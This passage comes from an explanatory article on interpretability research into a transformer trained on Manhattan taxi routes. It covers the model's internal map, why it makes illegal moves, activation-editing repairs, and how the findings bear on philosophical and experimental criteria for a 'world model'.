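By step 1,500, the model had learned the legal moves at most intersections but could reliably identify few of the intersections. The features later spread apart, and the grouping weakened slightly as individual intersections became easier to distinguish. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that the grouping first helps the model predict legal moves and later persists because it makes errors less serious. Their explanation for why it persists is a hypothesis, since they didn't train a model without the grouping for comparison.

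### Why a model with a good map failed the tests

The routes used to draw the distorted map were much harder than those in training, with origins and destinations typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data. Because the model had learned from random walks, it also wandered. Sometimes it was still at least 20 moves from its destination after making 60. Such states made up 0.1% of states on ordinary rides but 5.4% in the test, and more than half of the illegal moves happened in them.

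In these situations, the signal for the true intersection weakened and the noise from other intersection features grew. Beckmann and colleagues traced the illegal moves to several combinations of the two:

- In 25% of cases, a wrong intersection with a fairly similar feature became the most active.
- In 24%, the true intersection was still the most active, but others added support for moves that were illegal there.
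- In 29%, the signal was so weak that the most active intersection had almost nothing in common with the true one.
- In 16%, the model was also close to giving up on the route, and a feature that promotes stopping had become active.

Removing the noise at layer 18 cut the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. The edit left the signal for the true intersection unchanged, so the result supports interference as a cause of the illegal moves.

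The researchers then tried a repair that could run throughout a ride. After every move, they added the feature for the taxi's true intersection at layer 11.

| Test | Original model | With the true position reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Rides with no illegal move, including long routes | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour rides that ended at the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

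The repair shows that the later layers can use a clear position signal well. The researchers had to supply the correct position from outside the model, so the repair isn't a practical fix. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so either the added signal was sometimes too weak or the model had other problems.

The compression score depended heavily on the rest of the route. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes and could read the correct shared intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. In another experiment, they changed only the destination, and the score fell from 0.983 for the nearest destinations to 0.167 for the farthest. A low score is therefore poor evidence that the model places the two routes at different intersections.

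Some of Vafa and colleagues' conclusions still hold. They defined recovering the street network as accepting every valid route and no others, and the random-walk model still fails by that definition. The models trained on shortest routes also have much poorer maps. Only 12.7% of intersections could be read with at least 90% accuracy for the original street lengths, and 17.1% for altered lengths. Training data made a larger difference than model size, since smaller random-walk models had maps about as good as the large one's. The smaller models also made fewer illegal moves, but that may be because they had trained for longer.

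### Correspondence and use

The position swaps bear on Williams's condition for representation, that a system must use the match between its internal structure and the world. Shea had argued for a similar condition in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014). Williams gives the example of place cells in the hippocampus. In some models of route planning, an animal uses the connections between these cells to find a short route before it moves. The route is good only if the connections match the layout of the place.

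*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) turns similar ideas into conditions for experiments. It starts with a simple function, such as a linear probe, that converts activations into a simplified description of the world, then adds conditions to rule out trivial cases. The right-hand column applies these conditions to the Manhattan model.

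| Condition | Requirement | Manhattan model |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function gives the description from the input | Coordinates are much easier to read than in an untrained network |
| Emergent | No equally simple function gives the description from the output | One next move can't identify the intersection |
| Causal | The description helps determine the output | Swapping the position changes the move |

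A model that represented only the legal moves would not meet the condition for emergence, because the legal moves can be read from the output. The Manhattan model meets it because it also distinguishes intersections that have the same exits.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg look at a network's internals because a system can behave well without a model of the world. For example, a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table. Their minimal definition of a world model doesn't require it to represent the results of actions, but the street tests suggest that the Manhattan model does represent them. The evidence that the model uses its representations is strongest for the taxi's position and the direction to its goal, weaker for the streets, and absent for the coordinates.

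Williams's concern is that a model might match the world only by matching its training text. This is hard to test with the Manhattan routes because they contain only moves along real streets, so a model that predicts the routes well also follows the streets well.

### Does the map carry over to a new task?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, proposed a more demanding test. If a model has learned how a system works, it should use that knowledge when it learns a new task from a little data. They trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Its force predictions followed no sensible law, and the formula that best described them changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

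The results were closer to the Manhattan grouping in Othello, a board game in which players place discs on 64 squares. A model trained further to reconstruct the board often got the board wrong but still got the set of legal moves right. On new tasks, models also tended to treat different boards as similar if those boards allowed the same moves. The researchers interpreted this as evidence that the models relied on the legal moves instead of the full board.

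The Manhattan model shows that grouping by legal moves can exist alongside a detailed map. But nobody has run the 2025 paper's test on it. Researchers could assign an arbitrary label to each intersection, train the model to give the label after some of the routes that lead there, and check its answers for other routes to the same intersections. If the model mixed up the labels of intersections with the same exits, its map would be less useful for new tasks than the position swaps suggest. Telling those intersections apart would be evidence that the model can use the map for more than choosing the next turn.

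The taxi model also doesn't show whether features in language models are arranged similarly. Manhattan has a fixed set of intersections with at most eight moves from each, and the model's training data contained no ordinary text. A landmark has no comparable list of legal next words, so the closest equivalent would be to compare how neighbouring features change next-token probabilities. The known neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature suggest that shared subject matter has a larger influence in language models.
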